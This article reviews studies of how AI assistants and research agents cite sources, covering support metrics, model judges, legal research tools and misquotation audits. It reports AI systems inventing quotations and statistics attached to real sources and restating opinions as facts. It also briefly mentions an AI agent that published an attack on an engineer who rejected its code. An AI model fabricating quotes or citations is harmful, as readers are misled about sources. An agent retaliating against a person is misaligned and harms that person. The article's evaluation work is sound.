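| ChatGPT | 86% | 29% | 59% |
| Grok | 74% | 45% | 91% |

Links to Canadian news became about twice as common in answers from ChatGPT and Grok. They did not increase for Claude and Gemini, while the share of answers naming the outlet rose to almost all. A model can name an outlet just by repeating it from the question, as Gemini seems to have done with the broadcasters in 2025. Determining whether attribution had improved would require checking whether the answers drew on the outlets they named.

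Bridgman and Owen also asked the models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. Where a model had some information about a story from its training, 92% of its answers gave no source. This omission is harder to fault, because the models cannot look up what they were trained on. The same event may have reached a model through several newspapers, a news agency and Wikipedia, so a model that named the *Globe and Mail* would usually be guessing. It would be more honest for the model to state that it is answering from memory and can't identify the source.

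### Agency reports, licensed copies and summaries

So far, the correct source has been whichever publisher the auditors had in mind. In practice it is often unclear who that should be.

News agencies such as Agence France-Presse (AFP) sell their reports to hundreds of outlets, which print them with or without changes. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalog of errors found in the study, includes an example of incorrect attribution about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake. Perplexity's answer included the phrase "According to RTBF," the Belgian broadcaster, although the RTBF articles came almost entirely from agencies. Crediting RTBF is arguably fair, because it chose to publish the report and is responsible for what appears on its site. AFP may not be the origin either, since in a disaster agencies often relay a count from the authorities.

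A fairer test would check whether the assistant reported the sources credited on the page it read. The RTBF articles carried a joint byline with AFP, so Perplexity had that information and left it out. If the *Harnwick Post* had copied the *Courier* without acknowledgment, an assistant that read only the *Post* would have made the same mistake in good faith, and the *Post* would be at fault. An audit that compares the answer only with the true origin doesn't distinguish between these cases.

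Licensed copies create a different conflict, between crediting the original publisher and citing the page the model read. *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages, but Yahoo News republishes some of its articles. In one Tow Center query, ChatGPT linked to the Yahoo copy. Columbia Journalism Review treats this as a failure, and for the publisher it is one, because Yahoo gets the reader and the advertising revenue. But ChatGPT had presumably read Yahoo's page. Linking to *USA Today* would have earned a better grade but been less honest by the standard of faithful citation, because ChatGPT was not allowed to open that page. An answer could satisfy both standards by crediting *USA Today* and stating that the link goes to a copy at Yahoo News.

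This defense does not apply to every copy. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune* but still linked to an unofficial republication of one of its articles. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the *Tribune*'s ten excerpts. Both tools could presumably access the originals, so there was little reason to link to copies.

A page that summarizes another page is riskier than a copy, because the summary can introduce mistakes. Digital Content Next's *AI search has a news citation problem* (2025), an article from a trade association of online publishers, reports on the Tow Center's study and lists eight tools as the ones tested. The list includes Google's AI Overviews, Claude and Meta AI, which the Tow Center did not test, and leaves out DeepSeek, which it did. An assistant that repeated the list and cited this article would be citing a real source that fully supports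 a false statement. A reader who checked the citation against the article would find that they matched, and would have to go back to the original study to find the mistake.

Even an organization's summary of its own work can be inaccurate. The EBU's press release was headlined with the claim that assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time, and DW repeated this in its first paragraph. In the study, the 45% covers answers with any serious problem, including those that only lacked a link or left out context. The study separately found that 15% of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's content got it seriously wrong.

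## Sources that do not support the claim

In the Harnwick example, the *Courier*'s article reports the 31 percent fall in thefts only for the station, so it does not support a claim about the whole city. This kind of mismatch is harder to notice than a dead link.

Whether a source supports a claim doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Digital Content Next's faulty list of search tools would fully support an answer that repeated it, while a true sentence that cites only an irrelevant page is unsupported.

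Support also comes in degrees. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used three labels in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. A source gives full support if it contains all the information in the sentence, partial support if it contains some, and no support if it contains none. They suggest putting "according to the citation" in front of the sentence and asking whether the result is accurate. The Harnwick sentence fails that test but would get partial support, because the article does describe the guarded parking and a fall of 31 percent.

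### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually score support with two measures, which Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, define in roughly this way:

> Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ claims that need a source
>
> Citation precision = citations that support their claim, fully or in part ÷ all citations

Suppose an assistant writes a longer answer about Harnwick, with eight sentences that need a source and nine citations.

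| Sentence | Citations | What the sources contain | Fully supported sentences | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | One each | The whole sentence | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Two | A different half of the sentence each | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | One | Part of the sentence | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Two | Nothing in the sentence | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | None | | 0 | 0 |
| Total | Nine | | 5 of 8 | 7 of 9 |

Recall is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%, and precision is 7 out of 9, or 77.8%. The sentence without a source lowers only recall. The two irrelevant links on sentence 7 lower precision, and that sentence also lowers recall, but only because no other link supports it.

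Small differences in definition affect these figures. *Wyvern* (2026) counts a citation toward precision only if the claim's sources together fully support it and the citation either supports the claim alone or is needed for that full support. Under this rule, the link on sentence 6 no longer counts, and precision falls to 66.7%. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), whose formula serves as a training reward, gives half credit for partial support, which raises recall to 68.8%. Hwang and colleagues' benchmark gives half credit in some cases where the judge has only a source's title. Published percentages with the same name may therefore not be comparable.

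Measuring precision alone also rewards a system for citing very little. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on 72 research tasks in Chinese law. It rated each citation on whether the legal authority exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the claim, then multiplied the three ratings and averaged the products into a Trust score. Farui, a legal assistant, came first with 0.913, although it covered less than half of the required issues and offered almost no authority for them. Its average rating for supporting the claim was 0.908. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed any one of them, so part of Farui's lead must come from a rule that gives a report with no citations a perfect score of 1.

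### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models in a study published in May 2026. Each time a sentence cited a source, their software checked whether the link worked, and a model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows the results for the eleven frontier models.

| Model | Link works | Same topic | Facts supported |
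|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
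| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Links worked at least 94% of the time, but only 39 to 77% of the pairs passed the fact check. Three open-source models did worse overall and often failed to produce a report with citations. If the figures are right, a reader who opens a link and finds a page on the right subject still knows very little about whether it supports the sentence.

The figures in the last column are probably too low, though, because several of the rules count against the models. For example, the judge looked at each citation separately. In the worked example, sentence 5 needs both of its sources, so each would fail alone, and the single link on sentence 6 would fail too. Only four of the nine citations would pass, so the answer would score 44%, although its precision is 77.8%.

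Scores can also fall because the software treats a closing citation as covering all the uncited sentences before it. Some of those sentences may be introductions or the model's own conclusions, which need no source, but the method doesn't exclude them. A model that puts one link at the end of each paragraph will lose more points to this rule than one that links every sentence. Some of the differences between models' scores may therefore reflect where they place their links.

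The judge fails a fact if the page contradicts it, if the page doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. *CompareDR* (2026) grades more finely, with separate verdicts for partial support, contradiction and insufficient material, and it doesn't count failure to obtain a source as a contradiction. The difference matters for honesty because stating the opposite of what a source says is worse than adding a detail the source doesn't mention.

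For the topic check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page after 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They do not state whether the fact check used more of the page. If it did not, any fact past the cutoff would count as absent. They calibrated the fact check by reviewing 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, but give no figure for how often the reviewers agreed with the judge.

Rao and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark in which 78% of citations from OpenAI's deep research agent and 94% of those from Claude with search were supported. Newer models are unlikely to be that much worse, so stricter counting probably explains much of the gap. Rao and colleagues add that such benchmarks overestimate reliability if they don't account for fabricated links.

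The number of questions is unclear too. Onweller and colleagues describe 130, but report that 83.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's attempts and 16.7% of those by the open-source model Pixtral Large produced valid citations. No whole number out of 130 gives either percentage, but 25 and 5 out of 30 do, and the other models' percentages also fit a total of 30. Pixtral Large's score would then be based on five reports. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is still large enough to take seriously, but gaps of a few points in the middle of the table are too small.

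### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on tool calls for two of the models.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22. Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and led to pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload.

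The paper doesn't state how many citations each figure rests on, but the percentages allow a guess. At a limit of 10 calls, 92.3% of Claude's links worked and 74.4% of its facts passed. No sample smaller than 39 citations gives both percentages, and the figures for 50 and 70 calls fit samples of 49 and 47. At that size, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so Claude's decline from 30 calls onward could be chance. GPT-5.4's figures mostly fit samples of about 100 to 140. In the main test it had 2,159 links checked, or about 72 per report if there were 30 reports, so a sample of 120 might come from only two reports. One bad report could then account for much of the drop at 150 calls.

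The main test also fits poorly with the curve. Onweller and colleagues report that the frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls in that test, yet GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than its score at every limit from 10 upward. Both models probably score lower with deeper searches than with very shallow ones, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

Overload is only one possible cause. An agent's software may also show the model less of each source when there are more to fit in. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small research agent and found that the share of cited claims with a supporting source rose from 45% to 58% when the model saw more of each source. If the same holds for larger models, agents could search widely without lowering the share of supported claims, as long as developers don't shorten the pages.

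A deeper search can also turn up material that is harder to cite. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 Plus more search tools in stages. A tool for finding statutes slightly improved both the amount of legal evidence in its reports and the Trust score. Adding a tool for court cases raised the evidence score from 0.34 to 0.49 but lowered Trust from 0.80 to 0.74. The reports now cited 146 cases, up from 4 with no tools. The model still made only about four tool calls per report, so overload is very unlikely to explain the drop in Trust. A court decision contains facts, arguments and exceptions that are easy to garble, while a statute can often be restated almost word for word. Likewise, an agent with two tool calls may score well because it attempts only simple claims.

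Weaker support from sources does not necessarily mean worse answers. In *DeepStress* (2026), a test of search agents with up to 100 tool calls, models with strong reasoning kept getting more final answers right as the limit rose. The models and tasks differ from Onweller and colleagues', so the two results cannot be compared directly. But they suggest that an agent's answers could become more accurate while its citations become less reliable, in which case neither measure could replace the other.

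### Where the support gets lost

A deep research system often consists of several agents, each a language model with its own task. In a typical design, a searcher condenses the pages it finds, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the final report. The agents may reword a fact three times, and they have to carry its citation over correctly each time.

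*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the agent at which a citation goes wrong. A model judge tests a sentence that an agent wrote against everything the agent received. The judge first collects every input passage that supports the sentence. If these passages do not support all of it, the sentence is a hallucination. The judge then removes passages that came without a citation and checks whether the rest still suffice. Finally, it checks whether the sentence has citations and whether the cited passages are enough to support it. The first test that the sentence fails determines the type of error.

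| Error | What went wrong | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's input does not support the whole sentence | A sentence on a Japanese food-safety survey added two points that were not in the notes |
| Reliance on uncited input | The sentence needs a passage that had no citation | The orchestrator took a point about investment models from an uncited note and attached a journal article to it |
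| Uncited output | The input had a citation, but the sentence has none | A note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, and the orchestrator dropped the link |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence cites only some of the sources it needs | A press release backed PwC's $1 billion investment in AI, but "0.5% of annual fee income" came from other documents |

Hallucination here means that the agent went beyond its input, whether or not the additions were true. Hirsch and colleagues note that the page cited for the Japanese survey discusses some of the added points, so the model may have known them from training. Someone checking only the page would have counted those points as supported, although the citation would not have been faithful.

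They applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 questions. The first two columns below are theirs, and the last is the share of sentences that fail citation recall multiplied by the share of errors that are hallucinations. This is a rough estimate because one sentence can contain more than one error.

| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations among errors | Estimated sentences with hallucinations |
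|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

MS-Agent has half the citation recall of AI-Q but probably invents less. Many of its errors are citations that were lost or misplaced before the final report, which sometimes cites the system's internal notes instead of the original pages. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, repeatedly attached invented statistics to sources that do not contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of writing and research quality. Citation recall would rank MS-Agent well below AI-Q, even though MS-Agent might be the more honest system.

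To trace an error, Hirsch and colleagues start with the agent that wrote the final text. If the sentence fails a test, they attribute the error to that agent and stop. If it passes, they follow the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and test again. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator agent, and most of the rest came from the researcher agent.

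84.7% of the errors were traced to the orchestrator, although it made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences and the researcher did in 70.8%. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. Another is probably the order of testing. If the researcher writes an uncited note and the orchestrator relies on it, both have made a mistake, but the trace stops at the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore better read as the share of errors the orchestrator could have prevented than as the share it alone caused.

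That is still a good reason for a developer to start with the last agent. Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes separately on AI-Q, with 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with short extracts copied from the cited pages, since only 3.8% of those extracts had errors. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. The extracts raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The added instruction raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Report quality hardly changed.

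Both fixes make sense and need few resources, but the evidence that they work is weaker than it appears. The recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so chance could produce a gain of 5 points if the runs were independent. A question-by-question comparison might be more conclusive, but Hirsch and colleagues do not report one. Unmodified AI-Q also scored 58.7% on the 20 questions of the first experiment and 64.5% on these 50, a larger difference than either fix produced.

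### How far model judges can be trusted

Apart from link checks, nearly all of the figures so far rely on a language model to classify whether a source supports a sentence, because people would take too long to read thousands of pages. Hirsch and colleagues asked graduate students to classify 50 of AI-Q's sentences, with a third person settling disagreements between the first two. The automatic method gave the same label 76% of the time.

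Some agreement would occur by luck, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Hirsch and colleagues' kappa was 0.62, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement. The two students' kappa with each other was 0.71 before the third person stepped in, so the method did only a little worse than another person would have. With just 50 sentences, though, the true agreement could be from about 63% to 86%.

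Agreement varies widely in other checks. Hwang and colleagues compared a Gemini judge with experts on the same claims and found 69% agreement on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% on individual citations. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 for a small OpenAI model that sorted citation failures into categories. The people in that study also agreed closely with one another, which suggests that its categories were easier to apply. Raw agreement can make a judge look more accurate than it is when one label is very common. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a case with 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59.

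The direction of the errors affects reported rates more than their number does. Errors split equally between both directions would partly cancel out, but model judges tend to be lenient. Hwang and colleagues found this with Gemini, and Thakur and colleagues found it with GPT-4o in a much larger comparison. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on 45 sets of answers submitted to TREC, a yearly information retrieval competition. In the part of the study where the humans didn't see GPT-4o's labels, they judged 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages.

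| Label | Human judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

GPT-4o and the humans agreed on 56% of the pairs when the humans hadn't seen its label. For other questions, the humans saw GPT-4o's label before they decided, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase is probably because people deferred to the label, so a validation study that shows people the model's answer first will make the model look like a better judge than it is.

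GPT-4o's errors also make the differences between systems look smaller. Thakur and colleagues' figures imply that it labeled as fully supported about 75% of the pairs that humans had labeled that way, and about 27% of the others. If humans would find 40% of one system's sentences fully supported and 80% of another's, GPT-4o would report about 46% and 65% at the same error rates. The better system would still rank first, but its lead would shrink from 40 percentage points to 19. This fits with Thakur and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o and the humans ranked the 45 submissions in similar order despite often disagreeing about single sentences.

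That calculation treats the human labels as correct, but they were often wrong. A new human judge reviewed 537 of the disagreements without help and sided with GPT-4o in about half of them and with the original human in about a third. The original labelers had missed facts in the middle of long passages, or seem to have relied on what they already knew about the subject. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, or rated a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme. A second language model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o more than either human did, so several models asked for a verdict may all make the same mistake.

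Current judges are probably better than GPT-4o, which is an old model, but they need the same kind of check. In Onweller and colleagues' test, a lenient judge would push scores up while the strict rules push them down, and without an agreement figure nobody can tell which effect is larger. Published support rates are better evidence that one system is much better than another than of how often a system's citations support its claims.

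### Misgrounded answers in legal research

Lawyers especially need sources that support their statements, because a court will ask what authority a statement rests on. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three legal research tools and graded the answers by hand. The tools were Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

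"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" calls a correct answer grounded if its key statements cite valid and relevant legal documents, ungrounded if those statements have no citations, and misgrounded if they misinterpret the source they cite or cite one that does not apply. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

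Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, because a false statement about a source is still false. An ungrounded answer counts only as incomplete. By this definition, the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33% of the questions. These headline figures combine answers that were wrong about the law with answers that misstated a source, although they are often quoted as a rate of bad citations.

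The hallucination rate is measured per answer, so longer answers have more chances to fail. Westlaw had the highest rate, and its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI had one of the lowest rates, but it left more than 60% of the questions without a complete answer. It gave about as many accurate answers as hallucinated ones.

LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations." Magesh and colleagues accept this only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it returned a real case decided by another judge. An answer from Westlaw credited a court with recognizing players' property rights in the online game Second Life. The cited decision contained those words, but only in describing an announcement by the defendant,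 the company that runs the game.

Whether a legal source supports a claim also depends on whether the source is still good law. Lexis+ AI described one California decision on vehicle searches as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned it. An older opinion may match a sentence word for word but no longer be valid support because a higher court has rejected it. Magesh and colleagues would call that citation misgrounded, but an evaluator that compares only the sentence with the cited page would accept it. Withdrawn medical guidelines and outdated casualty counts raise the same problem.

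The grading was careful but disputable. A fourth grader, working only from the written criteria, gave the same final label to 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers (kappa 0.77). A more serious limit is that the tests date from March to May 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a commentary on legal research, advises caution for this reason. Li and colleagues' newer systems averaged 0.92 to 0.96 for describing their authorities faithfully and 0.89 to 0.92 for using them to support the right claim. Those ratings suggest that most legal citations are now accurate, though they concern Chinese law and use a different scale.

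Missing citations also deserve attention. One of Westlaw's answers stated a rule about the powers of courts with a proper citation, then an exception to it with none. The wording of the exception appeared only in a search result below the answer, in a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues consider such omissions dangerous because they make it harder to check the claims most likely to be false.

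## Altered quotations and opinions restated as facts

In the Harnwick example, the assistant quotes police chief Ana Roth as calling the result "better than we had planned for," but the *Courier* printed "a little better than planned." The difference is small, but by using quotation marks, the assistant presents its altered wording as Roth's exact words.

A misquotation puts words in quotation marks that the credited person or text did not use. An assistant can invent the whole remark or alter a real one, as it did here. It can also copy a real remark correctly but credit it to Roth when the station manager said it. An exact quotation can mislead too, although it falls outside this definition. If Roth had said "better than we had planned for, because we had planned for almost nothing," an assistant could quote the first half accurately but leave out how little had been planned for.

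### How often assistants misquote the news

In December 2024, the BBC put 100 questions to the same four assistants that the EBU later tested in a larger study. According to the foreword, 13% of the quotes sourced from BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the cited article. The BBC published this often repeated figure in February 2025.

According to the main text, the journalists found eight such quotes, and 62 responses contained BBC quotes. Eight divided by 62 is 13%, but this divides a number of quotes by a number of responses. Many responses probably contained more than one quote, which would put the share of faulty quotes below 13%. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, repeated the foreword's wording. The sample is also small enough that, even read as a share of responses, 8 out of 62 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 23%.

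Every assistant except ChatGPT produced at least one of the eight errors. When the singer Liam Payne died, his family wrote that they would remember his "kind, funny and brave soul." Perplexity changed "funny" to "loving," added "always" and turned "forever live" into "live forever." Each change makes the statement more like a standard tribute, as one might expect from a system that predicts likely words.

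The later EBU study has a much larger sample. Of the answers to its shared questions, 1,053 contained direct quotes, and the journalists rated whether the quotes matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. They found a significant problem in 12% of these answers and a lesser one in another 28%.

| Assistant | Answers with quotes | Serious quotation problem | Lesser quotation problem |
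|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% |
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% |

These rates are again per answer, not per quote. The share of answers with serious problems ranged from 2% to 25% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster had only about 46 answers with quotes, so some of that spread is due to chance.

The BBC's 13% includes every altered quote, while the EBU's 12% leaves out changes that the journalists thought would not mislead anyone. If the EBU had also counted every altered quote, its figure could have been as high as 40%. A higher figure wouldn't mean that assistants got worse, because the BBC looked only at quotes from its own articles.

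Some of the EBU's examples are paraphrases inside quotation marks. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented two quotes and altered a third. Union leader Sharon Graham had said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts." Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions," which is close in meaning but much more formal and less angry. Other alterations change the meaning. The European Parliament had stated that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation." Perplexity wrote that the criteria "remain unmet," which changes a statement of principle into a judgment about Türkiye.

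### What quotation marks promise

News organizations have strict rules on quoting. The EBU's toolkit states that quotes "should match exactly the words used in the cited source." A 2009 version of the Associated Press's news values required quotations to be "accurate, and precise." According to the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *Cleaning Quotes*, the AP stylebook forbids altering a quotation, even to correct minor grammatical errors, and calls for extreme care when using an ellipsis to remove a slip of the tongue.

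The rule is harder to follow than it looks. The article is by a former correspondent in Newfoundland who often worried that an exact quote would only draw attention to a speaker's lack of education. A reporter who tidies up the premier's sentences also has no good reason to leave a fisherman's unchanged.

American libel law is more lenient. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over a magazine profile by Janet Malcolm. The dispute was over six quotations, none of which appeared word for word in more than 40 hours of recordings, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Malcolm said she had not recorded all of their conversations.

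Masson argued that any deliberate change beyond grammar or syntax should count as a knowing falsehood. The justices rejected this 7 to 2, the American Journalism Review reports. They held that a deliberate alteration counts only if it "results in a material change" in the meaning. They reasoned that reporters often reconstruct a remark from notes, and even with a tape have to turn rambling speech into readable print.

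Two of the six quotations illustrate the test. On tape, Masson said he had taken the name Moussaieff because he "just liked it." The article quoted him as saying "it sounded better," which hardly changes the meaning. On tape, he also defended a provocative sentence at the end of a lecture by saying, "I really believe it." The article quoted him as saying of the same sentence, "I don't know why I put it in," which is close to the opposite. Masson won the right to continue his suit but eventually lost. A second jury found that some of the quotations were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless enough for libel, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*.

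The test decides when a public figure can win damages, so it is a low standard for good quotation. The reasons for leniency also mostly don't apply to a retrieval-augmented assistant, which has the article's text in its input and doesn't need to decipher hasty notes or transcribe speech. The newsroom rule therefore seems the fairer standard for assistants that quote retrieved pages.

The count depends heavily on the standard. The EBU's definition of a significant problem, one that could materially mislead the reader, is close to the Supreme Court's test and gives 12%. The newsroom rule would also count most of the lesser problems, for a total of up to 40%. This stricter standard also has the advantage of requiring less judgment. Two careful people can agree that "savage" was changed to "drastic" and still disagree about whether the change is material.

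### What a text search can check

Software can apply the strict rule without a model judge. It searches the cited page for the quoted words in the same order, ignoring differences in spacing and in the style of the quotation marks. This takes very little compute and avoids the leniency that Thakur and colleagues found in GPT-4o, but it checks only whether the words are on the page.

| Quotation | In the source? | What the search would miss |
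|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's version of the statement by Payne's family | No | Nothing |
| A police quote about the death of broadcaster Michael Mosley, which Perplexity took from a BBC article it did not cite | No | The words are real, and only the citation is wrong |
| "Balanced and fair," said by Ukrainian minister Yulia Svyrydenko, which ChatGPT credited to President Zelensky | Yes | The speaker is wrong |
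| "Analysis stands or falls with me now," from Malcolm's article | Yes | On tape, Masson added that it had "nothing to do with me" but with what he had discovered |

The Mosley quote shows that not every failed match is an invention. The evidence of invention is much better for the Birmingham quotes, because the reviewers also searched beyond the cited pages and found nothing.

Cuts are especially hard for software to check. In Malcolm's article, Masson says a senior colleague, Kurt Eissler, urged him to keep quiet about his dismissal because it was "the honorable thing to do." Masson concludes, "Well, he had the wrong man," which makes him sound proud of having no honor. On the tape, Eissler also suggested that Masson might get his position back in a few years if he kept quiet. In that context, Masson may have meant that he wouldn't trade his silence for a job. Malcolm didn't mark the cut,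 so a search for the whole passage would fail. If she had added an ellipsis, the result would have depended on whether the software allowed gaps. A tool that rejects all ellipses will flag many honest quotations, but accepting them all will let cuts like this through.

Translation can make an accurate quotation look altered. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini misquoted one of the broadcaster's satirical segments. The EBU's report translates Gemini's French words as "it's not a Nazi hello, no, no, no" on one page and "it's not a Nazi salute, no, no" on the next, and a search for one version would not match the other. A search has to compare the original wording, which an assistant that answers in another language may not display.

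A news page may itself misquote a speaker, so a quotation can match the page and still be wrong. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war," but he had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Radio-Canada's reviewer noted that several outlets had reported him as denouncing a "stupid" trade war, and suspected that ChatGPT's error came from there. If any of those outlets had put quotation marks around all three words, checking ChatGPT's quotation against that outlet's page would not have caught the error. Confirming what Trudeau said requires a recording or a full transcript.

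A simple program would also test text that is in quotation marks for other reasons, such as titles and irony. It would miss sentences copied from a source without quotation marks, which NPR found in one of Perplexity's answers. To find those, the program would have to compare the whole answer with the page.

A search is still a good first filter. A failed match on an English text page is a strong reason to look more closely, though a match doesn't show that the quotation is fair. Developers can also avoid altered wording by having software copy the passage from the source instead of having the model retype it.

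### Invented quotations in print

In one of the best-documented recent cases, the technology site Ars Technica published an article on February 13, 2026, about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer. An AI agent had published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The article linked to Shambaugh's blog and quoted him, but Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* noted that the quotes did not appear there. A text search of the blog would have caught this. Shambaugh wrote that he had not spoken to Ars Technica and had never said or written those words.

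The site took the article down the same day, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Two days later, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher confirmed in Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations. He called this "a serious failure of our standards," apologized to readers and to Shambaugh, and wrote that a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site later fired Benj Edwards, one of the article's two reporters, as Futurism confirmed. Aftermath criticized the site for deleting the article, since newsrooms normally correct faulty articles and leave them up.

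In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Edwards said that he had been working in bed with a fever and had tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to "extract relevant verbatim source material." The incident record in OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) also lists ChatGPT, so it is unclear which system produced the words. Either way, Edwards wanted exact copies but got new sentences. The source was a public page in English that needed no translation or transcription, and a web browser search would have exposed the quotes within a minute.

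That check doesn't help when an article also invents the speaker. Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described one such case in a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *Hallucinations* page. A site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. The EFF tried the site's listed contacts and got no answer. The site then published another article quoting an invented executive director. Richman suspects, but does not assert, that the site used AI. There was no interview or document to compare the quotes with, so the only way to check them was to find out whether the EFF employed these people.

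### Opinions that lose their speaker

An assistant can avoid misquoting a source by paraphrasing it, but if it leaves out who was speaking, it presents an opinion as a fact. Suppose Roth, the police chief, told the *Courier* that the guarded parking had caused the fall in thefts, and the assistant writes "The guarded parking caused the fall" with a link to the article. A model judge might well accept the citation because the claim appears in the article. But the newspaper reported only that Roth believes it, and she has an interest in the project looking successful.

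BBC journalists found 23 cases in which assistants stated a commentator's opinion as fact, or presented one side of a debate as if it were settled. These made up 10% of the responses that cited the BBC, and more than half came from Perplexity. In one, Perplexity said the UK's Covid-19 inquiry report had found that the early response in Wales had been "passive, slow and disjointed." The words came from Kirsten Heaven, a lawyer for bereaved families. A text search would have found them in the BBC's article, but the article presented them as one party's accusation, not an official finding.

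In the EBU study, 6% of all answers had a serious problem of this kind and another 17% had a lesser one. For the Czech broadcaster ČRo, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history." Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. Sometimes an assistant attributes an opinion to the news organization that reported it. Gemini wrote of "critics, including SVT" in an answer about Viktor Orbán, although the Swedish broadcaster had only reported other people's criticism. This kind of error can damage a public broadcaster more than a wrong date would, because public broadcasters have a duty to be impartial.

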